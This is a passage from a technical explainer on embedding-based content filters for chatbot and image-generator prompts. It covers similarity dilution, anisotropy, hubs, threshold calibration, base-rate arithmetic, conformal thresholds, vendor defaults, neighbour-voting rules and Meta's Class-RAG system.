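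Gao and colleagues joined sentences from scientific abstracts in groups of ten and embedded each group as a single text. The more varied the sentences were, the further the group's vector was from the vectors of its sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Length alone had little effect. When the researchers repeated a sentence up to ten times, a search almost always returned the same nearest neighbour. When they joined the sentence to others instead, the search returned the same one only about 70 per cent of the time, and less often as the texts grew.

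Chunking repairs much of this damage, but it adds comparisons. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives a typical chunk size of 100 to 1,000 tokens. Splitting a 6,000-token prompt into 200-token chunks makes 30 chunks, so checking it against a bank of 10,000 entries takes 300,000 comparisons instead of 10,000. A cut might also fall in the middle of the violation. The provider can guard against that by making each chunk overlap half of the previous one, but this raises the total to 59 chunks and 590,000 comparisons and almost doubles the text the embedding model has to process.

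A chunk of 200 tokens still holds perhaps eight or ten sentences, enough to dilute a one-sentence violation. Smaller chunks dilute it less but lose more context. For example, the warning "never reply to a message like this one" may end up in one chunk and the sample scam in the next, where it looks like a real scam. Gao and colleagues propose splitting the text where its meaning shifts, and report that this works better than standard splitting methods.

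### Crowded vectors

Unrelated sentences had a similarity of 0 in the office example, but real embedding models seldom spread texts out so well. Their vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a fault known as anisotropy, so even the vectors of unrelated texts point in roughly the same direction. A common measure of crowding is the mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 − cos over all pairs of texts in a collection. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it settled at around 0.8 for the all-mpnet model, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.2 for e5-large, so two sentences picked at random had an average similarity of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively.

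Users of the E5 family have reported high similarity scores for unrelated text. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, GiliGold reported a score of 0.76 for "I just love fruit" and an unrelated sentence. A meaningless string of letters scored 0.82 with the word "here". One of the model's developers replied that scores range from about 0.7 to 1.0 because the team had trained it with a temperature of 0.01.

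At a temperature of 0.1, a matching text that is 0.1 more similar than a non-matching one counts 2.7 times (e¹) as much in the contrastive loss. At a temperature of 0.01, it counts about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as much. The loss is then close to zero, so further training does almost nothing to push unrelated texts apart.

The developer added that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute values. That is true for a search engine that shows the ten best results, but a filter compares the best score with a fixed number, so absolute values matter there. With the phishing provider's thresholds, a filter using E5 might well send the lentil soup example to review.

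The provider can raise the thresholds or stretch the scores over a wider range. Stretching keeps the scores in the same order, so a look-alike that outscored a violation will still outscore it. But crowding doesn't necessarily make the matches worse. Gao and colleagues note that the three models perform about equally well in practical tasks despite their very different distances.

### Hubs

Pooling also pulls long, mixed texts towards the middle of the collection. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that items near the centre appear closer to all the others. Such an item can become a hub, one of the nearest neighbours of very many queries. The averaged centre of the phishing bank had the same fault, scoring 0.95 with the harmless leaflet.

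Researchers measure hubs by counting how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of other items. *GICDM* (2026) reports these counts for image embeddings, with k set to 5. Even in the least affected case, the most frequent 1 per cent of images appeared more than four times as often as the average image, and 10 per cent of images never appeared. Without hubs, the most frequent 1 per cent would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and less than 1 per cent of images would never appear.

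Hubs become more common as vectors get longer. Lopez Fune studied a related effect in random vectors of 2 to 10,000 numbers. The cosine similarity of two independent random vectors typically differs from 0 by about 1/√m, where m is the count of numbers in each. For m = 1,536, that is about 0.026. Because the scores are so close together, a tiny change in the query can change which item ranks first. Real texts aren't random, and related texts still score higher than unrelated ones, so the experiment can't show how unstable a real bank would be.

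In a violation bank, a hub is an entry that is among the nearest neighbours of many prompts that have little to do with it. If those prompts score above the threshold, a single hub can cause a large share of the false positives. If the filter averages the labels of several neighbours, the hub affects the results for many prompts. A provider can look for hubs by running a sample of ordinary traffic through the filter and counting how often each entry appears among a prompt's nearest neighbours.

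*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven published ways to reduce the problem of hubs, which are items close to queries in general. Some of these methods lower a hub's score. Attackers can also create hubs.

### The limits of single-vector search

Better training might reduce all these faults, but some limits come from geometry. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how many numbers a vector needs if a search must be able to return any combination of documents. Take a collection of n documents. For every possible set of k documents, some query must score each member of the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

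d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof relies on the fact that the queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because each has to favour a document that the other has to reject. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them fit in the available space. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than OpenAI's larger model provides.

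Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct answers into their top 100 results.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain that failure. All the correct answers come from 46 documents, which Weller and colleagues could fit into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) later proved that the dimension needed for the largest possible margin grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the size of the set and n is the size of the collection. When k is small, the required dimension grows very slowly, even in huge collections.

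In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and computed a good vector for each query directly. These vectors found at least 95 per cent of the right documents on nearly all of 20 datasets, while trained models rarely found more than half. After extra training on the LIMIT dataset, a Qwen3 model answered its training queries perfectly but found only 7 per cent of the answers to new ones. A model that keeps many vectors for each text found 99.8 per cent.

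The theorem does little to limit a content filter. A search engine has to return the right set of documents, and the number of possible sets is enormous. A filter only has to determine whether a prompt's similarity to any entry exceeds the threshold, so it doesn't matter whether a phishing prompt matches entry A, entry C or both. Even if the filter had to pick out the one correct entry from a million, the formula would require only 6 dimensions. The limit could matter for a system that has to list every rule a prompt breaks, because it would have to return the exact combination of rules.

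A filter can block every violation in its bank and pass every known benign prompt, as long as no violation has the same vector as a benign prompt. An exact copy of an entry scores 1 and a text whose vector points in any other direction scores less, so a high enough threshold separates the two groups. But at that threshold the filter would catch almost no new violations. To catch them, the provider has to lower the threshold, and the filter then also flags negations and look-alikes. Adding dimensions to the embedding won't help unless the model is trained to use them to distinguish these texts from violations.

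## Setting the threshold

The right threshold differs from system to system, because how often prompts that score 0.8 break the policy depends on the embedding model, the bank of known violations and the traffic.

### A score is not a probability

Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from semantic caches, which store a chatbot's past answers and reuse one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A content filter applies the same test, but a false match causes a wrongful refusal instead of a wrong answer.

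Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, ran one cache with two embedding models, MiniLM and gte-base. Random pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. The threshold they used with MiniLM, 0.55, was below gte-base's average for unrelated questions, so with gte-base the cache treated practically every question as a match. They had to raise the threshold to 0.85 to put it at the same point in gte-base's distribution of scores as 0.55 in MiniLM's.

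Adjusting the threshold this way makes two models match about equally often, but the matches can still be bad. On two of the three datasets, with MiniLM at 0.55, a small LLM judge accepted the stored answer as an answer to the new question in only 2.1 to 3.9 per cent of sampled matches.

Error rates also vary between collections of text. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested a cache on chatbot conversations and on short search queries. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11 per cent of requests in one collection and 34 per cent in the other. They used a different embedding model for each collection, so the text alone may not explain the gap. A human check also suggested that labelling errors had inflated both figures. Even so, a provider that copied the 0.80 threshold from one system to the other would have seen a very different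 error rate.

To turn a score into a probability, the provider needs to know how common the score is among violations and among benign prompts, and how common violations are in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the three:

P(violation | s) = π v(s) / [π v(s) + (1 − π) b(s)]

Here π is the share of prompts that break the policy, v(s) is the frequency of score s among violations, and b(s) is its frequency among benign prompts. Suppose a score of 0.8 is 50 times as common among violations as among benign prompts. A prompt with that score has an 85 per cent chance of being a violation if one prompt in ten breaks the policy, but a 5 per cent chance if one in a thousand does.

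### Calibration step by step

To calibrate the threshold, the provider scores a sample of labelled traffic and chooses a value from the results. It begins with benign prompts drawn at random from its own logs. A more convenient sample can be badly misleading, as *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows for detectors that read a language model's internal signals. A threshold set on benign prompts with alarming content flagged 59 per cent of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, but the language models refused only about 4 per cent of those prompts.

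Raw logs also contain violations. If one prompt in a thousand breaks the policy, a sample of 100,000 holds about 100 violations, most of them probably near the top of the score range. A provider that treated the whole sample as benign and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would set the threshold to flag roughly the 100 highest-scoring prompts. Since most of those would probably be violations, the threshold would be far too high. People therefore need to label the highest-scoring prompts, but they can skip the low-scoring ones, which can't affect the threshold.

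The held-out violations come next. The provider has confirmed these but kept them out of the bank. They should ideally date from a later period than the bank's entries, because a random split would put near-copies in both sets.

The provider then runs both samples through the complete system, with the full bank, and records each prompt's highest score. Testing on pairs of texts is easier but misses most of the ways a false match can occur. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine embedding models both ways. The usual test scores each question against one labelled partner, while a live cache acts on the highest score among all its candidates, which may belong to a different entry. The strongest model's precision, averaged over a range of thresholds, was 0.833 on labelled pairs and 0.445 on the matches a live cache would have used. Part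 of that drop comes from the second measure itself, on which even a perfect model could have scored only 0.809.

The provider plots the scores of benign prompts and violations in separate histograms, which nearly always overlap. The provider then chooses a tolerable false positive rate, finds the score that only that share of benign prompts exceeds, and counts the violations that score below it. The figures below are invented and assume a sample of 10,000 benign prompts and 200 held-out violations.

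| Threshold | Benign prompts flagged | False positive rate | Violations missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 420 | 4.2% | 14 | 7% (4–11%) |
| 0.85 | 100 | 1.0% | 30 | 15% (11–21%) |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.1% | 72 | 36% (30–43%) |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.01% | 130 | 65% (58–71%) |

A provider that tolerates 1 per cent would choose 0.85 and report a miss rate of 15 per cent, with an interval of 11 to 21 per cent. A rough 95 per cent interval for a miss rate m, measured on n violations, is

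m ± 1.96 √(m(1 − m)/n)

The table uses Wilson's version of this formula, which works better for small counts. To halve the width of the interval, the provider needs about four times as many violations. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so the true miss rate may lie well outside it if next month's violations are of a new kind.

False positive rates need intervals too, especially low ones. Ten flags among 10,000 benign prompts are compatible with a true rate from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. On a service with a million prompts a day, that range corresponds to about 500 to 1,800 false alarms daily.

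### The base-rate problem

Suppose a million prompts arrive each day and one in a thousand breaks the policy. Suppose also that the filter has the same error rates as Galinkin and Sablotny's nearest-neighbour lookup, which flagged 3.13 per cent of benign prompts and missed 11.96 per cent of jailbreaks.

The filter catches about 880 of the 1,000 violations and also flags about 31,300 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Its precision is therefore 880 / (880 + 31,300), or about 2.7 per cent. A reviewer of the flagged prompts would look at about 36 harmless ones for every violation.

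The same filter looked much better in its own test because jailbreaks made up about 9 per cent of the prompts there. Keeping the error rates fixed and changing only the share of violations gives these results for a million prompts:

| Share of prompts that break the policy | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (as in the test) | 81,400 | 28,400 | 74% |
| 1% | 8,800 | 31,000 | 22% |
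| 0.1% | 880 | 31,300 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 31,300 | 0.3% |

The number of false alarms barely changes down the table, because almost all traffic is benign in every row. The miss rate has little effect on precision. The test used a fifth of the collection, about 316 jailbreaks, so the interval around the 11.96 per cent miss rate runs from roughly 9 to 16 per cent. Precision stays between 2.6 and 2.9 per cent across that range.

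The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent, about a thirty-fifth of the measured rate, for half the flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes a large sample. Even if a filter flags none of 3,000 benign prompts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1 per cent.

In the invented calibration table, a threshold of 0.90 comes close to this goal. It would catch 640 of the day's 1,000 violations with about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of 39 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would catch another 210 violations but raise 9,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation can do and on what happens to flagged prompts, since a wrongful refusal inconveniences the user more than a second automatic check does.

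Published error rates are easy to misjudge without this arithmetic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on embeddings and reports that it wrongly flags 5.4 per cent of benign prompts at the default setting. On the same million prompts, that would be about 54,000 false alarms a day.

### How false alarms grow with the bank

A threshold that works for a small bank can fail as the bank grows, because every new entry is another chance to match a benign prompt by accident. Suppose a benign prompt has a probability p of scoring above the threshold against any one unrelated entry. It avoids matching that entry with probability 1 − p. If the matches are independent, it avoids all N entries with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the false positive rate is

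1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When Np is small, this is close to Np. Ten times as many entries then means about ten times as many false alarms.

| Entries in the bank | False positive rate when p is one in a million | False alarms per million benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 95,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 632,000 |

To keep the rate at 0.1 per cent with 100,000 entries, the provider would need a threshold strict enough to lower p to one in 100 million.

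Face recognition has the same problem, since a search compares one photograph with everyone in a database. The American standards institute NIST gives the same formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* and adds a version for databases made up of groups. If a person from group i has a probability pᵢⱼ of falsely matching any one entry from group j, and the database holds nⱼ entries from that group, the false positive rate for group i is

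1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)ⁿʲ

where the product runs over all groups. Topics do in a violation bank what demographic groups do in a face database. Imagine a bank of 100,000 entries, 5,000 of them about phishing. A harmless prompt about bank security has a one in 10,000 chance of matching each phishing entry and a one in 10 million chance of matching each of the others. Its overall chance of a false match is about 40 per cent. A prompt on an unrelated subject, with a one in 10 million chance for every entry, has a false positive rate of only 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of the traffic concerns bank security, the average rate is 1.4 per cent, a figure that hides how badly the filter treats bank employees. Providers should therefore measure the rate separately for subjects that resemble their violations.

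Correlation between entries lowers the overall false positive rate. If the 100,000 entries in the first example were really 1,000 violations with 100 near-identical copies each, all copies of a violation would match the same benign prompts. The bank would behave like one of 1,000 entries, with a false positive rate near 0.1 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. Real banks fall between these extremes. However the entries are related, the rate can't exceed N times the average p, which it reaches only when no benign prompt matches more than one entry. A single hub can account for most of that average.

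NIST notes that some face-search algorithms keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows by adjusting the high end of the scores for non-matching faces. A content filter can get a similar effect if the provider recalibrates the threshold after each large batch of additions. But if the whole bank shares one threshold, each batch raises it for the older entries too, and they stop catching some of the rewordings they used to catch.

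### One threshold or one per entry

A single threshold is simple to set and explain, and the provider can estimate it from all the labelled data at once. But it treats every entry alike. In the phishing bank from the first section, the harmless leaflet scores 0.86 against entry A, the email in a bank's name, and only 0.51 against entry C, the copied login page. Entry A needs a high threshold because banks, journalists and the police all write about such emails. A much lower threshold might work for entry C if few benign prompts come near it.

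Stable Diffusion's checker has a separate threshold for each concept, but with only 17 concepts, its developers could set them by hand. For a larger bank, the provider can score ordinary traffic against each entry and set the thresholds so that every entry has the same small rate of false matches. Limiting each entry to one false match per million benign prompts keeps the total across 1,000 entries to at most 0.1 per cent. Estimating a rate this low takes several million prompts, which a small service may not have.

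The alternative is to learn each threshold from experience. Xin and Abouelseoud reimplemented a cache method called vCache that does this. For each entry, it records the similarity of past matches and whether each was correct, and fits a curve:

P(correct | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

The fitted value t is the similarity at which a match is as likely to be right as wrong, and γ sets how sharply the probability that a match is right rises around t. The method also estimates the uncertainty in t. When that uncertainty is higher, the cache more often skips the match, generates a fresh answer and uses the result as another observation. This is meant to keep the expected error rate below a level chosen in advance.

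vCache never uses an entry with fewer than six observations, two of which are artificial starting points. In a content filter, the four real ones would have to come from human reviewers or some other trusted check, so a bank of 10,000 entries would need at least 40,000 labelled matches. Popular violations would collect theirs quickly. A rare but serious one, such as a request about a particular poison, might match nothing for months, and without a fallback the filter would not act on it at all. It seems sensible to start every entry on the global threshold and move it to its own once enough labels have come in.

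### Percentiles of leave-one-out scores

A provider without labelled traffic can get a rough threshold from the bank by scoring each entry against all the others. These scores estimate how similar a new violation will be to those already stored. If 95 per cent of the entries score above 0.78, a threshold of 0.78 should miss about 5 per cent of new violations of the same kinds.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this idea to warn test pilots. Its system compares the aircraft's predicted state with stored unsafe states, and uses the distances among those stored states to set the alarm threshold for a chosen miss rate. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the security company Sangfor uses a percentile for the opposite purpose, to help staff find new kinds of harm. Its system picks out traffic that is further from the training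 data than 99 per cent of training examples are from their own neighbours.

The phishing bank shows how this can go wrong. Entries A and B have a similarity of 0.80, while C's nearest neighbour is A, with a similarity of 0. The leave-one-out scores are 0.80, 0.80 and 0. A threshold low enough to catch C from the other two would also flag the lentil soup, which scored 0.60. If someone then added a second copy of C, both copies would score 1.00, and a threshold just below 0.80 would appear to catch everything, although the bank would contain no new information about login pages. Anyone computing these percentiles should remove duplicates first. The method also uses no benign prompts, so it gives no estimate of how many false alarms the threshold will cause.

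### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods are a family of statistical techniques that add a guarantee to this kind of ranking. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply one to phishing detectors, using only legitimate emails for calibration. Given n benign scores s₁, …, sₙ, a new item with score s gets the value

p = (1 + number of sᵢ that are at least s) / (n + 1)

and the system flags it if p is no greater than the target false positive rate α. With 1,000 benign examples and a target of 1 per cent, the system flags an item if at most nine of the examples score as high. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest benign score.

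The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new prompt is benign and comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,001, just under 1 per cent, and ties can only lower the chance that it is flagged. The argument holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the embedding model.

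It does require the calibration examples and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) says this holds if the examples and the prompt are all independent draws from one distribution and the scoring method was fixed before anyone looked at the examples. Live traffic may not meet the first condition, since a news story or a new group of customers can change what people ask. Bista and colleagues calibrated a detector on legitimate emails from the Enron company and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection. It flagged 2.1 per cent of them, against a target of 1 per cent. They also give a bound for such cases. If the two distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the false positive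 rate is at most α + ε, though a provider seldom knows ε.

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this may be too weak for an organisation that applies one calibration set to many items. With 1,000 benign examples and a 1 per cent target, the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991, assuming no ties. The rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent, and has about a 46 per cent chance of exceeding 1 per cent. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest benign score instead of the tenth lowers that chance to about 3 per cent, but lets more violations through. Bates and colleagues developed corrections of this kind that hold for every possible threshold at once.

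Larger calibration sets reduce the effect of an unlucky draw. In the phishing tests, the false positive rate averaged 0.6 per cent at every set size from 100 to 2,000 examples. With 100 examples, the standard deviation between draws was 0.6 percentage points, so some draws exceeded the 1 per cent target. With 1,000 examples, it was 0.2 points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

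Conformal guarantees don't limit missed violations, which can rise sharply. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a conventionally tuned threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of legitimate mail flagged 4.0 per cent. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8 per cent, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent. These models returned only 10 or 11 different scores, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. Cosine similarities avoid this problem because they vary almost continuously, but a filter that takes a vote among ten neighbours still has it, since the vote has only 11 possible results.

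The provider can use the same ranking argument to limit misses. It scores n held-out violations, chooses a tolerable miss rate δ, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. A new violation from the same source then falls below the threshold with probability at most δ. For 200 violations and a δ of 10 per cent, k is 20. In the invented calibration table, 14 violations scored below 0.80 and 30 below 0.85, so this threshold would lie between those two scores. A 1 per cent false positive rate requires a threshold just above 0.85. No single threshold meets both targets, so the provider has to relax one, improve the embeddings or the bank, or handle scores between the two thresholds differently.

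Exchangeability is harder to defend for violations than for benign prompts, because people who write violations change their wording once the filter starts blocking them. Adding an entry to the bank can raise a prompt's best score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the limit on misses still holds, but the limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed. After adding entries, the provider needs to score benign traffic again before relying on the old false positive rate.

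### Shipped defaults

Commercial filters come with a default threshold. The Arize guard's similarity threshold of 0.8 appears in its settings as a cosine distance of 0.2 (1 minus the cosine similarity). The guard's documentation, Guardrails AI's *Arize Dataset Embeddings* (2024), uses 0.25 in its sample code. Customers can replace the embedding model, but the documentation includes no advice to change the threshold when they do.

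In the makers' test, the guard missed 13.6 per cent of jailbreaks and flagged 13.95 per cent of harmless prompts. Gilhuly calls the harmless ones "regular prompts" and emphasises the low number of missed attacks. Guardrails AI describes them more precisely as role-play prompts designed to look like jailbreak attempts. The false positive rate on everyday traffic is therefore probably lower, but by how much would have to be measured. At the tested error rates, if one in a thousand of a million prompts were a violation, the guard would catch 864 violations and raise about 139,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.6 per cent. The makers reported only one pair of error rates, so a customer can't tell from them whether a distance of 0.15 would work better.

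The software company WSO2 uses a lower default in its *Semantic Prompt Guard*. A prompt matches a phrase at a similarity of 0.65, whether the embeddings come from OpenAI, Mistral or Microsoft's Azure service. If they came from gte-base, which isn't among the listed options, a filter set to 0.65 would block nearly everything. The same default applies to lists of denied and allowed phrases, but raising it blocks fewer prompts with a deny list and more with an allow list.

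WSO2 advises customers to start at 0.65 and adjust the value "based on observed behavior", and offers a setting that shows the matched phrase and its score. The setting helps with false alarms, because users complain about them and staff can see which phrase was responsible. Missed violations rarely produce complaints, so a customer who tunes the filter this way will tend to keep raising the deny threshold. The customer needs a set of held-out violations to measure how much the filter has stopped catching.

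## What happens after a match

A threshold determines which entries count as close. The provider also needs a rule for turning those entries into a decision, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same prompt.

### One prompt under several rules

Suppose the phishing provider adds two benign entries to its three violations: the leaflet that warns about scam emails and the request for lentil soup. A user asks for the fake notice from a lender, which the filter should block. The notice has a similarity of 0.97 to the leaflet, 0.96 to entry A (the email in a bank's name), 0.60 to entry B (the parcel text message), 0.28 to entry C (the copied login page) and −0.28 to the soup request.

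| Rule | Result for the notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Block if the best score against a violation exceeds 0.90 | 0.96 | Block |
| Follow the label of the nearest entry | Leaflet, benign | Pass |
| Block if more than half of the three nearest are violations | 2/3 | Block |
| The same vote, weighted by closeness | 27.5/60 = 0.46 | Pass |
| Block if the best violating score exceeds the best benign score | 0.96 − 0.97 = −0.01 | Pass |
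| Vote with a separate threshold for each entry | 1 violation, 0 benign | Block |
| Ask a person if the best violating and benign scores are within 0.05 | Gap of 0.01 | Review |
| Give the neighbours to an LLM judge as examples | A, B, leaflet, soup | Judge decides |

A filter that blocks on the best score will block a prompt after a single match with a known violation, even when several benign entries are closer. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter of this kind with 13,811 stored jailbreaks. Its threshold is the one that catches the most jailbreaks in a validation set while flagging at most 1 per cent of benign prompts.

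A vote uses the labels of the k nearest entries. If yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a benign entry, the score is

p = (1/k) Σᵢ yᵢ

*SALLIE* (2026) applies this formula to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt, and averages the result over several layers. The choice of k can change the decision. The notice passes when k is 1 and fails when k is 3. If k were 5, the vote would include the whole phishing bank, so every prompt would score 3/5, including the soup recipe.

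A weighted vote gives closer entries more influence. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the usual formula:

s = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(1 − cosᵢ)

The weights for the notice are 32.5 for the leaflet, 25 for entry A and only 2.5 for entry B, so B can no longer change the result. The guard that Ronchetti audited, kNNGuard, has just 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and sets k to 13. It takes one vote with embeddings and another with a language model's activations. If one score is clearly further from one half than the other, the guard uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two. But a lopsided vote can still be wrong. On content-safety prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, with one of the two language models tested, the ROC-AUC was 0.811 for the embedding vote, 0.587 for the activation vote and 0.755 for the combination.

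Another option is to subtract similarity to benign content from similarity to violations. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested this on chatbot responses, using the average embedding of each class. Similarity to the average safe response alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, about as good as guessing. Using the difference between the two similarities raised it to between 0.588 and 0.738, probably because subtraction removes some of the similarity that comes from shared subject matter. This score was still weak. In one collection, at thresholds meant to let through 5 per cent of unsafe responses, it accepted only 15 to 26 per cent of the safe ones.

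### Voting with a threshold for each entry

A leaflet stored as a benign example can exempt a phishing request that resembles it. Setting a separate similarity threshold for each stored entry makes this less likely. Suppose a text must score above 0.90 to match entry A, a known violation, and above 0.98 to match the leaflet. The phishing request then matches only entry A, so the filter blocks it, while a close copy of the leaflet still counts as benign.

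In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a system they built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu to find posts that stir up hostility between men and women. For each new post, CaseLaw retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 labelled posts. Each labelled post has its own similarity threshold, and CaseLaw drops any that fall below theirs. It then gives the new post the most common label among the rest. If two labels tie, it chooses the one with the higher average similarity. If no labelled posts remain, a person reviews the new post.

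Increasing k from 4 to 16 raised recall for violating posts from 73 to 82 per cent and precision from 72 to 85 per cent. Increasing it further to 24 changed little. The vote's accuracy also depended on the mix of entries in the bank. When the most common label had eight times as many entries as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6 to 51.4 per cent. When three-quarters of the entries belonged to groups of near-duplicates, the average F1 score across labels fell from 83.8 to 69.5 per cent.

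Much of CaseLaw's accuracy comes from a step before the search. A model called NoteCap rewrites each post as a short record of its topic, main claim and style, along with six to eight of the riskiest original fragments. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, average recall was 67 per cent with embeddings of the raw posts and 87 per cent with embeddings of NoteCap's records, presumably because the records remove harmless text that would otherwise dilute the vector. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, although they call the system training-free. A policy change does require only new labels and thresholds in the bank.

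### Human review and the second stage

Human review takes a lot of labor if the filter sends reviewers every prompt in a wide band of scores. In the invented calibration table, 4.1 per cent of benign prompts and 29 per cent of violations scored between 0.80 and 0.90. If a service received a million prompts a day and one in a thousand were violations, reviewers would get about 41,000 benign prompts and 290 violations daily. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take roughly 340 hours. A video platform can hold a post until someone reviews it, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds.

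An LLM judge can take the reviewers' place as a second stage. If the search misses a share m₁ of violations, and the judge wrongly clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses

1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Suppose the provider sends every prompt above 0.80 to a judge that wrongly clears 10 per cent of violations and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of benign matches. The false positive rate falls from 4.2 to 0.42 per cent, but the miss rate rises from 7 to about 16 per cent. Even a perfect judge would leave the miss rate at 7 per cent, because the search misses that share of violations and they never reach the judge.

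The provider can remove that limit by sending every prompt to the judge and using the search only to choose examples for it. This requires far more computation, since the search no longer filters out the harmless majority.

### Class-RAG: two safe and two unsafe examples

Meta built an early system of this type for prompts to image generators. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts. To choose them, the researchers clustered a larger collection and kept the examples at the clusters' centres. Each entry has an embedding, a label and a larger language model's short explanation of the label.

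For every new prompt, Class-RAG retrieves the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. It adds all four, with their explanations, to the input of a judge, a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to use such examples. The probability that the judge assigns to "unsafe" becomes the prompt's score. Retrieving a fixed number of examples from each side gives the judge a benign comparison even when all the closest entries are violations, but it can also bring in useless examples. For the phishing notice, the judge would receive the soup recipe, because the bank has only two benign entries.

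Any flaws in the entries also affect the judge's decisions. In one of Meta's examples, the new prompt describes a surgeon guiding a scalpel. The two unsafe entries describe surgery in nearly the same words as one of the safe entries, and one unsafe entry comes with the explanation that surgery might trigger self-harm. Another entry's explanation reads "fail to query metagen", apparently a leftover error message.

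Retrieval made no measurable difference on unaltered prompts from the collection used for training, where Class-RAG and a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned without retrieval both had a perfect PR-AUC of 1.000. Class-RAG did slightly better when the researchers altered the text. Retrieval made more of a difference on two outside collections, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion. The table gives PR-AUC for unaltered prompts.

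| Examples available to the judge | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Original bank | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Original bank plus 212 new entries | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| Original bank plus 850 new entries | 0.685 | 0.977 |
| Original bank plus 1,691 new entries | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The new entries raised the I2P++ score from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining, and the first 212 produced more than half of the gain. Chen and colleagues say that such a change takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. On both collections, however, using examples from the original bank gave worse results than using none.

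The gain probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers took the new entries from the same two collections as the test prompts, much as TikTok took its seeds from the trends it was testing. In addition, all the safe prompts in I2P++ are captions from a single set of photographs, so the added examples may have helped the judge recognise that style as well as learn what makes a prompt unsafe.

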